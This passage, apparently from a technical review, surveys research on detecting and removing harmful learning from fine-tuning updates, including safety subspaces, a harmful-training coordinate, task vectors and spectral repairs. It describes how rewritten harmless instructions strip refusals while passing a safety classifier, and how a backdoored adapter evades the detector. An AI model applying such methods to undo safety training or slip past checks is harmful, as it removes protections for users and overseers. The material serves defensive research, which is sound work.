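These results suggested that safety might depend on a small share of the weights, which a developer could protect. But Wei and colleagues also found that freezing these weights during fine-tuning was not enough to keep a model safe. Training could still undo the refusals that depended on them by changing other weights.

### Projecting known updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea on five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. They built one candidate subspace from the alignment update and another from the change produced by training the base model only on safe answers. For each weight matrix, they took the k largest singular directions on the output side, put them in the columns of a matrix U, and formed

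P = UUᵀ

For any later update Δ, the part inside the candidate subspace is PΔ, and the part outside it is Δ − PΔ.

They fine-tuned each model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA and on 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails. They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K, a set of elementary word problems. They measured harm by having GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers to dangerous requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5. As controls, they used k randomly chosen singular directions of the same alignment update and the top k directions of a random matrix.

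The subspace did not contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the useful one, though a subspace specific to safety should. The share of squared length inside the subspace, ‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖², grew in proportion to k for both kinds of update, and random subspaces contained just as much.

The top directions of the alignment update had unusually strong effects on behaviour. With only the part of the mathematics update along the top quarter of these directions, Llama 3.2 1B scored 21%, compared with 16 to 17% for random directions. The same projection of the harmful update gave a harm score of 3.29, compared with 3.05 to 3.11 for random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful changes alike, because the model is sensitive to any training along them.

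The table gives the scores for all five aligned models before fine-tuning, with the top quarter of directions, and with the full update.

| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% → 53% → 61% | 1.55 → 1.80 → 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% → 64% → 72% | 1.47 → 1.71 → 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% → 74% → 81% | 1.30 → 1.56 → 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 21% → 36% | 2.80 → 3.29 → 4.07 |
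| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 24% → 30% | 1.74 → 2.34 → 3.41 |

In four of the models, keeping the top quarter of the directions preserved similar shares of the gain in mathematics and the rise in harm. For Llama 3.2 1B, the shares were about 35% and 39%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept about a third of the rise in harm and none of the gain in mathematics. It may not be a real exception, because its whole gain was only seven points and some of it returned when the researchers kept half of the directions.

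### Trying to clean a mixed update

A developer is more likely to face a single update that contains both harmful and useful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the top directions of the alignment update, the supposed safety subspace, from the result. This was worse than removing random directions, because harm fell at about the same rate but mathematics performance fell faster.

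The paper also gives scores for models that kept only part of the mixed update. In Llama 2 7B, the full mixed update raised mathematics accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. Keeping the top half of the directions gave 25% and 2.15, which is half of the accuracy gain with less than a third of the added harm. Keeping half of the directions of a random matrix gave exactly the same two scores, so the choice of directions added nothing, and the better ratio probably came from making the update smaller. Without this random control, the result would have looked like partial separation.

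### How much the updates overlap

These projections test only subspaces built from safety training, and some other set of directions might still be specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for one by comparing pairs of updates. For each update, they took the fewest singular directions that account for a chosen share of its squared length. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ hold k₁ and k₂ such directions, the overlap is

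‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Some overlap occurs by chance. Random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For example, random subspaces of dimensions 10 and 20 in a 100-dimensional space would overlap by 0.2 on average.

All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the closest pair in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates overlapped more. This is evidence against a separate safety subspace, which the alignment and harmful updates should share because the harmful update undoes the refusals that the alignment update teaches. In the models trained only on safe answers, the useful and safety updates were the closest pair.

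Some of this may be due to how the models were trained. The useful and harmful runs started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, while the alignment update came from a company's much larger training process. But that can't explain the result for the safety-trained models, where the useful update was closer to the safety update than to the harmful one.

The overlap measure can also give a high score to two updates that are easy to tell apart, because it compares only their output patterns and ignores signs. For example, uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ have an overlap of 1 even if v₁ and v₂ are at right angles and the updates respond to completely different inputs. An update also has an overlap of 1 with its own negative.

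Ponkshe and colleagues found similar results in activations. Activations for harmful prompts from two datasets did not always overlap more with each other than with activations for mathematics prompts.

The best defense of the earlier view comes from steering. Researchers have found a direction in a fixed model's activations that affects refusal. Deleting it stops the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this evidence but argue that it shows local control over refusal, which is weaker than a stable subspace that affects only safety and survives fine-tuning. Safe LoRA is also more selective than the methods they tested. It projects an update only where it differs too much from the alignment update, whereas their experiments applied the same fraction to every matrix or, in one model, to a single layer at a time. A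 selective rule could still work better, but their results weaken the main reason to expect that.

### A coordinate for harmful training

Later work found that harmful training does leave a readable sign in the weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, began with three sets of reference runs: one on harmful answers, one on refusals of harmful requests, and one on ordinary conversation, mathematics and code. They averaged the updates from the harmful runs to get μ_C. They also averaged each of the other two sets, and took the midpoint as a non-harmful reference, μ_N. They then approximated any new update by

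Δ ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

with both coefficients at least zero, and defined the harmful-objective coordinate as

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

An update with γ_C = 0.2 and γ_N = 0.6 has s_H = 0.25. This value gives the update's position between two references and does not imply that a quarter of the data was harmful.

The researchers trained 760 LoRA adapters on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, varying the harmful share of the data from 0 to 100%. Within each model, the rank correlation between the harmful share and s_H was at least 0.986. Auditors could therefore rank adapters by how harmful their training had been without running the models or seeing the data.

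The coordinate's sign reflects what the model learned to do with harmful requests, not just their presence in the training data. Bao and colleagues tested this by training pairs of adapters on identical prompts in the same order with the same random seed. One adapter in each pair learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. When these requests made up 5% of the data, a randomly chosen complying adapter had a higher s_H than a randomly chosen refusing one 99.8% of the time. At 1%, the figure was 84.3%.

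However, the original coordinate covers only the kinds of harm in the reference runs. The researchers also trained adapters with a backdoor that made the model produce toxic text only when a secret word appeared in the prompt. The coordinate ranked these adapters above clean ones 23.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding 24 backdoored adapters to the reference runs raised that rate to 72.1%.

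### Harm from harmless examples

A model can also lose its refusals without being trained on harmful examples. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmless instructions to make an aligned model more likely to refuse them, then paired each with its original helpful answer. After fine-tuning on these pairs, Llama 3.1 8B had an average harm score of 2.82 on dangerous requests, compared with 1.13 after fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data and 4.64 after fine-tuning on openly harmful data. A safety classifier flagged none of the rewritten examples.

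Their explanation is that the model learns to answer where it would have refused, and does the same with harmful requests. In a simpler experiment, they inserted four alarming keywords into harmless instructions. When the words were scattered throughout, the original model refused 91% of the instructions, and after fine-tuning on them it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests. When the words were at the end, the original model refused 94%, but after fine-tuning it failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests. Presumably it could learn to ignore words in a fixed place, which left its refusals elsewhere intact. Each condition had only one training run, but the difference is large.

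If the same change makes a model answer both harmless and harmful requests, the update may not contain a separate harmful part to delete. This is a problem for any method that looks for a separate harmful direction.

Wang and colleagues also compared the resulting updates with those from two harmful datasets, LLM-LAT and ShadowAlign. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for updates at right angles. They calculated it over all the weights in one type of attention matrix, then over the 5% of those weights that differed most between training on rewritten instructions and training on the originals.

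| Harmful dataset and weights | Rewritten instructions | Original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-LAT, all | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| LLM-LAT, selected 5% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| ShadowAlign, all | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| ShadowAlign, selected 5% | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The evidence for a shared harmful component is weak. The update from rewritten instructions was always slightly closer to the harmful updates than the update from the original, harmless instructions was. This gap widened on the selected weights because the original-instruction update's similarity to the harmful updates fell further, while the rewritten-instruction update's similarity did not rise. The two harmful updates also had a similarity of only 0.26 to each other, slightly less than the 0.29 between ShadowAlign and the original-instruction update.

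### Why detecting harm is easier than removing it

Bao and colleagues could reliably detect harmful training, but Ponkshe and colleagues could not selectively remove it. These results are compatible because harm can be detectable in an update even if no available projection removes only the harm.

Suppose the harmful direction is h = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The useful part of an update is (5, 0), and harmful examples add 2h, so the total is

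(5, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (6.2, 1.6)

The amount of this update along h is 6.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 5. Without the harmful examples, it would have been 3, so a detector that raises an alarm above 4 classifies both cases correctly. But removing everything along h leaves (3.2, −2.4) instead of the useful part, (5, 0), because the useful part also has 3 units along h. Subtracting only 2h would recover (5, 0), but the developer would need to know that a clean version of this update has 3 units along h. An average over other clean runs is accurate enough to set the alarm threshold, but not to determine exactly how much to subtract.

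In practice, h would come from a harmful training run, so it could contain some useful learning as well.

A detector can also work when its reference direction barely resembles the one it needs to find. Bao and colleagues computed the direction from non-harmful to harmful training separately for LoRA adapters and for full fine-tuning. In three of the four models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.006 or less. References from LoRA runs still ranked the fully fine-tuned models by their harmful share, with correlations of at least 0.916, because a small but consistent difference is enough to produce a ranking. But deleting one of these directions from the other would remove less than 0.004% of the other's squared length.

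Interpolating between a purely harmful and a purely non-harmful update also reconstructed their updates from mixed data poorly, so the mixed updates were not simple sums. The position of a mixed update between those two references, s_H, still rose almost linearly with the harmful share of the data, but most of what a developer would need to subtract the harmful part could not be predicted.

### Finding a known adapter in a sum

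Adding finished adapters together avoids this difficulty, because the parts exist separately and the total is exactly their sum. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) added together adapters for seven image-classification models that had the same architecture but different pretraining. Adapters trained for the same task on different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.0002, so each contributed an almost independent component to the sum.

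The researchers added together two, four or seven adapters, compressed the result, and checked whether it contained a particular known adapter. Their score was the cosine similarity between that adapter and the sum. This score perfectly separated sums that contained the adapter from sums that simply lacked it.

A harder version of the test replaced the missing adapter with another one trained independently on the same model and task. Pairs of such adapters had an average similarity of 0.424. A sum that contained the known adapter now scored higher than one that contained the substitute only 77.9% of the time. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the test detected the known adapter in about half of the sums that included it.

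None of these adapters was harmful, and they came from different starting models, which makes them easier to separate. A developer with one model and a mixed training set would have neither a finished harmful adapter nor different starting models to help. The experiment still shows that, even when a combined update is the sum of its parts, a detector may identify the kind of training without identifying the specific part a developer would have to subtract.

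### What a projection defence removes

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how much good change and how much bad change a projection removes. They studied models that improve by judging their own answers and training on the ones they prefer. The same weights produce the answers and the judgments, so learning from bad judgments can make later judgments worse.

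Zhu and colleagues' defence uses 16 question–answer pairs to find directions in which changing the weights would alter the model's verdicts. It then removes half of each training step's movement along those directions, a method related to the null-space projections that researchers use to edit facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, they split the removed part into components and used a separate set of correct judgments to estimate whether each component would have made the model's own judgments more or less accurate. A "harmful" component here is one that would have made those judgments less accurate, not one that would have made the model more willing to help with dangerous requests.

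| Share of the removed change | Normal training | Training under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 45.2% | 15.1% |
| Harmful | 40.1% | 76.0% |
| Unclear | 14.7% | 8.9% |

The attack concentrated training on questions where the model judged its own answers badly. Under this attack, the defence removed mostly harmful change and raised the share of good answers after three rounds from 74.5% to 85.2%. A random projection that shortened each step by a matching amount reached only about 80%, so the choice of directions mattered. In normal training, the same method removed slightly more beneficial than harmful change, and the share of good answers fell from 92.2% to 91.9%.

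The model's judgment is sensitive to movement along these directions, which can either improve or damage it. A projection therefore doesn't separate the good changes from the bad, but it can still be worth using when most of the change in the subspace is bad. Zhu and colleagues note that keeping the beneficial components would require a signal of which judgments are correct, which their defence does not have.

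### What linear tests cannot rule out

Ponkshe and colleagues used orthogonal projections, which remove everything along the chosen directions. An oblique projection removes one direction while leaving another untouched, even if the two are not at right angles. In the example with h, it could delete the harmful part and return exactly (5, 0), but the developer would need to already know the direction of the useful part, and usually doesn't for a new skill.

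Harm could also depend on a combination of changes. Suppose an update makes two changes, of sizes a and b, that are each useful alone but together cause harm equal to ab. Neither direction is harmful by itself, so a search for a harmful direction would fail. A rule that limited the two changes jointly might still reduce the harm with little loss of usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only linear subspaces, in open models with at most 7 billion weights.

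A projection can also only remove parts of an existing update. Retraining with different data or a different method can reach weights that no projection of the first update would produce. For example, Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and found that one method taught insecure coding with much less broad misalignment than the other. So failing to remove the harmful part of an update afterwards doesn't show that the model could not have learned the useful part alone.

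## Attempts to split an update without labels

Bao and colleagues needed known harmful training runs to score a new one. A developer often has none, because nobody has noticed the disposition yet or collected examples of it. Several recent methods try to split an update, or the gradients behind it, without examples of the harmful part.

To remove a disposition this way, a developer would want the components to reappear in repeated training runs, since otherwise they could be accidents of one run. Each component should also affect only one behaviour, and somebody has to decide which component is harmful.

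### Gradient Atoms

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, looks for directions in weight space that groups of training examples share. The idea is that many arithmetic examples push the weights in similar directions, and that a model learns arithmetic from this shared push. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient for each training example separately, at the same weights.
2. Correct for curvature. Some directions affect the penalty much more than others and would dominate the analysis. For each part of the adapter, the method keeps the 50 directions with the highest estimated curvature λ and divides the gradient along each one by roughly √λ. With curvatures of 100 and 1, a gradient of (10, 1) becomes (1, 1).
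3. Rescale each corrected gradient to length one and describe it as a sum of shared directions, called atoms. Sparse dictionary learning chooses the atoms and their amounts together, with a penalty that makes most of the amounts zero.
4. Give each atom a coherence score, which is the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that use it most.
5. Reverse the projection in step 2, which turns the atom into a weight change that a developer can add or subtract.

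Rosser applied this to a LoRA adapter for Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google. The training data were 5,000 instructions with answers, covering tasks such as arithmetic, grammar correction, code and creative writing. Of the 500 atoms, only 5 had a coherence above 0.5 and 43 above 0.1. Rosser describes most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures.

The five most coherent atoms matched short factual questions, grammar editing, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic, and sorting items into categories. The atoms grouped examples by how the model answers, regardless of topic. This is mildly encouraging, because flattery is also a way of answering that can occur on any topic.

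Rosser then added and subtracted five atoms at five strengths each. The table gives the share of 100 test answers that showed the behaviour, with the highest and lowest rates across all settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
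| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists is impressive for a direction that the method found without labels. The falls are harder to interpret because Rosser reports no comparison with random weight changes of the same size. The model also became incoherent at high strengths of the yes-or-no atom, and incoherence alone would stop it from answering yes or no.

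Rosser uses "refusal" for the third behaviour in the table, which is replying "Please provide the input" when an instruction leaves out the text to work on, not declining dangerous requests. With the atom suppressed, the model answers "Okay." instead. Rosser suggests that the atom may partly control how terse the model is, so it might not match a single behaviour. Several atoms can also cover the same behaviour, as three do for grammar correction and five do for code.

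It is also unclear whether the atoms are stable. Rosser doesn't report whether a second run finds the same ones, although the decomposition takes only about 25 minutes. The atoms do depend on the sparsity penalty. At a tenth of the chosen value, a typical atom covered about half of the training examples, and at ten times the chosen value there were no usable atoms.

The experiment did not test any harmful disposition. Like ICA, the method would merge French and capitals into one component if every example taught them in the same proportion.

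### ICA on activations

Independent component analysis (ICA) also looks for components without labels. *ICA Lens* attributes standard ICA's brittleness on language model activations partly to a few tokens with very large activations and partly to a few components that never converge. It therefore rescales every activation vector to length one and accepts a fit once 95% of its components have converged. In GPT-2 Small, these two changes raised the number of usable layers from 2 to 10 out of 12.

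Annotators could describe 142 of 150 randomly chosen components from three models, 127 of them with high confidence. A second annotator tested those 127 descriptions on new prompts, and the results fully supported 121 and partly supported the other six. Most of the 150 components responded to single words or short phrases, such as "after". Others responded to video-game language or to a repeated section heading.

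A component with a clear description may still cover only part of a concept. The word "bank" in a story activated separate components for finance, buildings and organisations, among others. Flattery could likewise be spread over several components, and a developer would have to find them all.

A fit that passes the 95% rule has converged, but a fit to different text might find different components. *ICA Lens* leaves it to future work to apply ICA to what each layer adds to the activations. Those components would still describe how a trained model processes text, so a developer would need to connect them to what training changed in the weights.

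### Repairing an adapter by compressing it

In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) studied how far they could compress an adapter before it stopped working. They corrupted 32,000 mathematics examples by replacing each worked explanation with one from a different question, while keeping the original question and its correct final answer. Training Qwen2.5-7B on these examples cut its GSM8K accuracy from 77.6% to 23.7%.

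They then compressed the rank-16 adapter without retraining it, discarding half of its directions and storing each remaining number in one bit. Accuracy rose to 82.9%, almost the same as the 83.2% from an adapter trained on the correct explanations.

Smaller models recovered less of the useful learning. The next table shows scores on a subset of the test problems under a stronger compression, which keeps only the largest singular direction and stores each of its numbers in one bit.

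| Qwen2.5 size | Original | Corrupted | Corrupted, then compressed | Clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.0% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.5B | 51.6% | 13.6% | 59.0% | 67.6% |
| 3B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| 7B | 75.6% | 22.8% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

In the smallest model, compressing the adapter restored performance to only 2 points above the original model's, while clean training raised it by 22 points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the compressed adapter gained nearly as much as clean training, though there was much less to gain.

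To locate the damage, David and colleagues split the corrupted update into its singular directions and tested every consecutive group, such as the first three or the fourth to the ninth. The leading directions did the most harm, the middle ones helped and the last ones had little effect. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, groups that included the leading direction averaged 24.0% on held-out problems, slightly below the original model's 25.0%, while groups that started somewhat further down averaged 28.7 to 31.8%.

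This looks like a separation of harmful and useful learning by size. But the controls on Qwen2.5-7B do not fit that reading very well:

| Part of the corrupted update kept | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 77.6% |
| All of it | 23.8% |
| Leading direction, one bit per number | 83.2% |
| Leading direction, full precision | 42.8% |
| The other 15 directions, full precision | 30.9% |
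| All directions, one bit per number | 65.1% |
| Random rank-1 projection, full precision | 80.1% |
| All of it, scaled to the length of the leading direction | 23.9% |

Removing the leading direction raised accuracy to only 30.9%, which suggests that this direction was not simply the harmful part. Keeping only a coarse form of that direction gave the best score. A random projection did nearly as well, even though it used no information about which directions were harmful.

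Much of the recovery comes from making the update smaller. David and colleagues found that shrinking the full-precision leading direction by a suitable factor recovered most of the accuracy that one-bit storage did. Their explanation is that a change can help in a small dose and do harm in a large one. If α is the share of an update that a developer keeps, accuracy might follow a curve such as

78 + 44α − 98α²

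These coefficients are made up, but they give 78% with no update, 24% with the full update and about 83% with 22% of the update. That is close to the main result, even though the update here is a single change with no separate good and bad parts.

Shrinkage may not fully explain the results. One-bit storage still did slightly better than shrinking the update to the same length. Scaling the whole update to the length of its leading direction didn't help, possibly because the leading direction already accounts for most of the length.

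A test on labelling figures in financial reports gives better evidence that useful learning can survive compression. David and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers that belonged to other items, which still taught it the vocabulary of the labels. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 53.0% after this training and to 73.8% after compression. If compression had only restored the original model, accuracy would have fallen back to 24.6%.

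The repair worked across three random seeds and several models, but the position and width of the harmful range of directions varied between models. The researchers needed held-out mathematics problems with known answers to choose which directions to keep. A developer trying to remove flattery would need a comparable test for flattery. David and colleagues leave open whether errors that arise naturally in training behave like the corruption they introduced deliberately.

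### Damage in the smallest directions

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, instead attribute the damage to the weak directions of a fine-tuning update. They assume that the update consists of a few strong directions that carry the new task, plus random noise that harms other abilities. The singular values of an n × n matrix of independent noise with standard deviation σ would stay below about 2σ√n. Their method estimates σ from the median singular value and deletes every direction whose singular value is below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median. In one matrix from a Llama model, this kept 30 of 3,072 directions.

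The tests of the method used two models, each fine-tuned separately on seven tasks. Fine-tuning on one task can severely damage performance on others. For example, training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions cut its GSM8K accuracy from 93.0% to 1.1%. The table compares the spectral repair with simple interpolation, which moves all the weights part of the way back to their values in the original model.

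| Average result | Spectral repair | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Damage undone on other benchmarks | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Gains kept on other benchmarks | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy kept on the trained task | 97.3% | 97.5% |

Interpolation undid almost as much damage as the spectral method, so the main benefit of choosing directions was preserving more of the incidental gains. On a combined score for each fine-tuned model, the spectral method did better on most of the Qwen models, while interpolation did better on four of the seven Llama models and tied on two.

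The repair also restored some lost safety behaviour. A Llama model refused 88% of harmful requests before training on a pronoun-resolution task, 75.5% after training, and 84% after the repair. But in Qwen trained on medical questions, fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from 95% to 99.5%, and the repair lowered it to 91.5%. The method had no information about which changes to refusal were desirable.

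These results need not contradict those of David and colleagues, whose corrupted adapter had only 16 directions in each matrix. Abro and Tahir used full fine-tuning, which leaves thousands of small directions. David and colleagues also put an error into every training example, while Abro and Tahir studied losses that nobody had put into the data. If every example taught flattery, the flattery would probably end up among the strong directions, and the spectral repair would keep it.

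### When the parts only work together

A split by size can also produce parts whose separate effects don't add up to the effect of the whole update. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied adapters from preference tuning, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The study divided each rank-64 adapter into a head, containing the 16 directions with the largest singular values, and a tail containing the rest.

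In one experiment, an adapter was trained on problems that mostly needed short, direct solutions. The original model solved 16.1% of similar test problems, and the full adapter raised this to 22.6%. Accuracy was 15.7% with the tail alone and 0.7% with the head alone, so the improvement seems to have required both parts.

If the two effects were additive, the full adapter would have scored close to zero. So the tail does almost nothing by itself but has a large effect when the head is present. A developer who tested the parts one at a time would misjudge what each contributes.

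Zhang and colleagues also trained a second adapter on multi-step problems and swapped heads and tails between the two. Each mixed adapter behaved most like its head used alone. The head therefore carried much of what distinguished the runs, and a tail from the other run could not replace the original. The two runs used different mixes of problems, so the swap doesn't show how much heads and tails would vary between repeats of the same training.

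### A theorem about the largest direction

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, prove a theorem about when the largest singular direction of an update is the unwanted one. They treat a LoRA update as a sum of example gradients, each with a part for the task and a part for the disposition, and make three assumptions:

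- The disposition pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, though the strength of the push may vary.
- The average push towards the task is spread fairly evenly over many directions, as it might be if the task has many subtopics.
- The average push towards the disposition is much stronger than the average push towards the task.

Let s be the average strength of the push towards the disposition, m the size of the average push towards the task, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. If u₁ and v₁ are the output and input sides of the largest singular direction, and u_S and v_S are those of the disposition, then

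|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m/(s√r) − ε

where ε shrinks as the number of examples grows. A value of 1 on the left means a perfect match. If s is four times m and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.9 with enough data. If s is only a fifth of m, the right-hand side is −1 or less, so the theorem says nothing, and more data would not help.

This approach could work where ICA and sparse methods fail, because it doesn't require the traits to vary separately across examples. In the French chatbot, every example teaches both French and the capitals, but the capitals might change the weights strongly in one direction while the change from French is spread over many. The largest direction in the update would then be close to the one for the capitals.

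However, the theorem assumes the difference in strength, an assumption that won't hold for every disposition. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that learning a malicious persona causes large gradients because safety training has made that persona improbable. By the same reasoning, flattering examples would cause only small gradients in a model that already tends to flatter, so flattery might not be the largest direction of the update.

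To test the method, they trained a model once, found the largest directions without using labelled examples of misalignment, and trained it again from the start while blocking movement along those directions. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, this removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. For a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

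The largest directions of an update can encode behaviour that a developer wants. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the largest directions in the updates of released OLMo, Qwen and Llama models matched newly acquired behaviours, including solving mathematics problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Automatically deleting these directions could therefore remove mathematical ability that the developer wanted to keep.

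Gilligan-Lee and colleagues accept that a person may need to inspect the directions and judge whether each one is worth removing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes one way to inspect them, which is to translate the largest directions into the words they make more likely. The words may show that a direction concerns capital letters, but not whether the developer wants capital letters.

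## Adding and subtracting task vectors

A developer who can produce an unwanted behaviour on purpose doesn't have to find it inside an existing update. They can train a second copy of the original model to show the behaviour, record how its weights changed, and subtract that change from the model they want to repair. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the recorded change a task vector. It is simply a training update, written τ, that someone adds to other weights or subtracts from them. The edited model has the weights

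θ_new = θ + λτ

where a positive λ adds the behaviour and a negative λ removes it. Ilharco and colleagues chose the size of λ by testing several values on held-out examples.

In their best-known experiment, they tried to make GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, write fewer toxic passages. They fine-tuned a copy on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. A classifier then judged the toxicity of 1,000 passages from each model. To check whether the subtraction had harmed general language ability, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

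| Model | Toxic passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less probable | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtracting the task vector reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did, and it raised perplexity by half a point. Subtracting a random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered. Another method removed toxicity only by making the model unusable.

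Ilharco and colleagues also added the vectors for two image-recognition tasks, which gave a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. Without using labelled Yelp reviews, they built a vector for judging whether those reviews were positive. They started with the vector for judging Amazon reviews, added one for predicting the text of Yelp reviews and subtracted one for predicting the text of Amazon reviews. In a small T5 language model, this raised accuracy from 88.6% with Amazon training alone to 89.9%. Training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 91.1%.

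### When one vector leaves other tasks alone

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out what has to be true for this arithmetic to work. Let f(x; θ) be the model's output for input x, and let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t. They assume that no input belongs to two tasks. A model has the task arithmetic property if, for a range of strengths α₁ to α_T,

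f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) when x is in D_t

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets

If task 1 is recognising traffic signs and task 2 is classifying satellite photos, subtracting the traffic-sign vector must not change the model's output on any satellite photo.

Weight disentanglement is an equivalent condition, which describes the output as a sum:

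f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T)

Each g_t is zero for every input outside D_t, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the sets. For a picture of a traffic sign, only g₁ can be nonzero, so only α₁ affects the result. The condition requires only that each vector affect nothing outside its own task. The functions may be nonlinear in the weights, and the model may be inaccurate.

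Real models satisfy this only approximately. For two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the failure with the disentanglement error:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = E₁[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))] + E₂[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the inputs of tasks 1 and 2. The function dist compares the label chosen by a model that has only the relevant vector with the label chosen by a model that has both. It equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. If adding the satellite vector changes 6% of the labels on traffic signs, and adding the traffic-sign vector changes 3% of the labels on satellite photos, the error is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09.

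They computed this error for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. The error was small when both strengths were small, but rose once the strengths exceeded 1.

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar limit for vectors transferred from one image model to another. Subtraction at half strength lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. At full strength, the drops were 35.2 points on the target task and 4.5 and 6.7 points on the control tasks. Beyond that, accuracy on the target and control tasks fell in parallel, so stronger subtraction only damaged the model overall.

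### Linearised fine-tuning

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that they could reduce interference by replacing the network with a linear approximation, both during fine-tuning and afterwards:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output, not of the training penalty, at the original weights. The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the input, so it can still recognise complicated pictures.

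They tested it on eight image-classification tasks with three sizes of CLIP. For addition, they added all eight vectors to the original model and averaged its accuracy over the tasks. For negation, they subtracted one vector at a time, as strongly as they could while keeping at least 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a general object-recognition test. Negation aims to make the model forget the target task, so lower accuracy on that task is better.

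| CLIP model | Original | Addition, ordinary | Addition, linearised | Negation, ordinary | Negation, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 81.3% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 85.1% | 88.5% | 18.0% | 7.9% |

After negation, ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same for both kinds of fine-tuning, at 60.7% and 60.8% for ViT-B/32, down from 63.4% originally. So the linearised vectors removed more of the target task for about the same loss of ImageNet accuracy.

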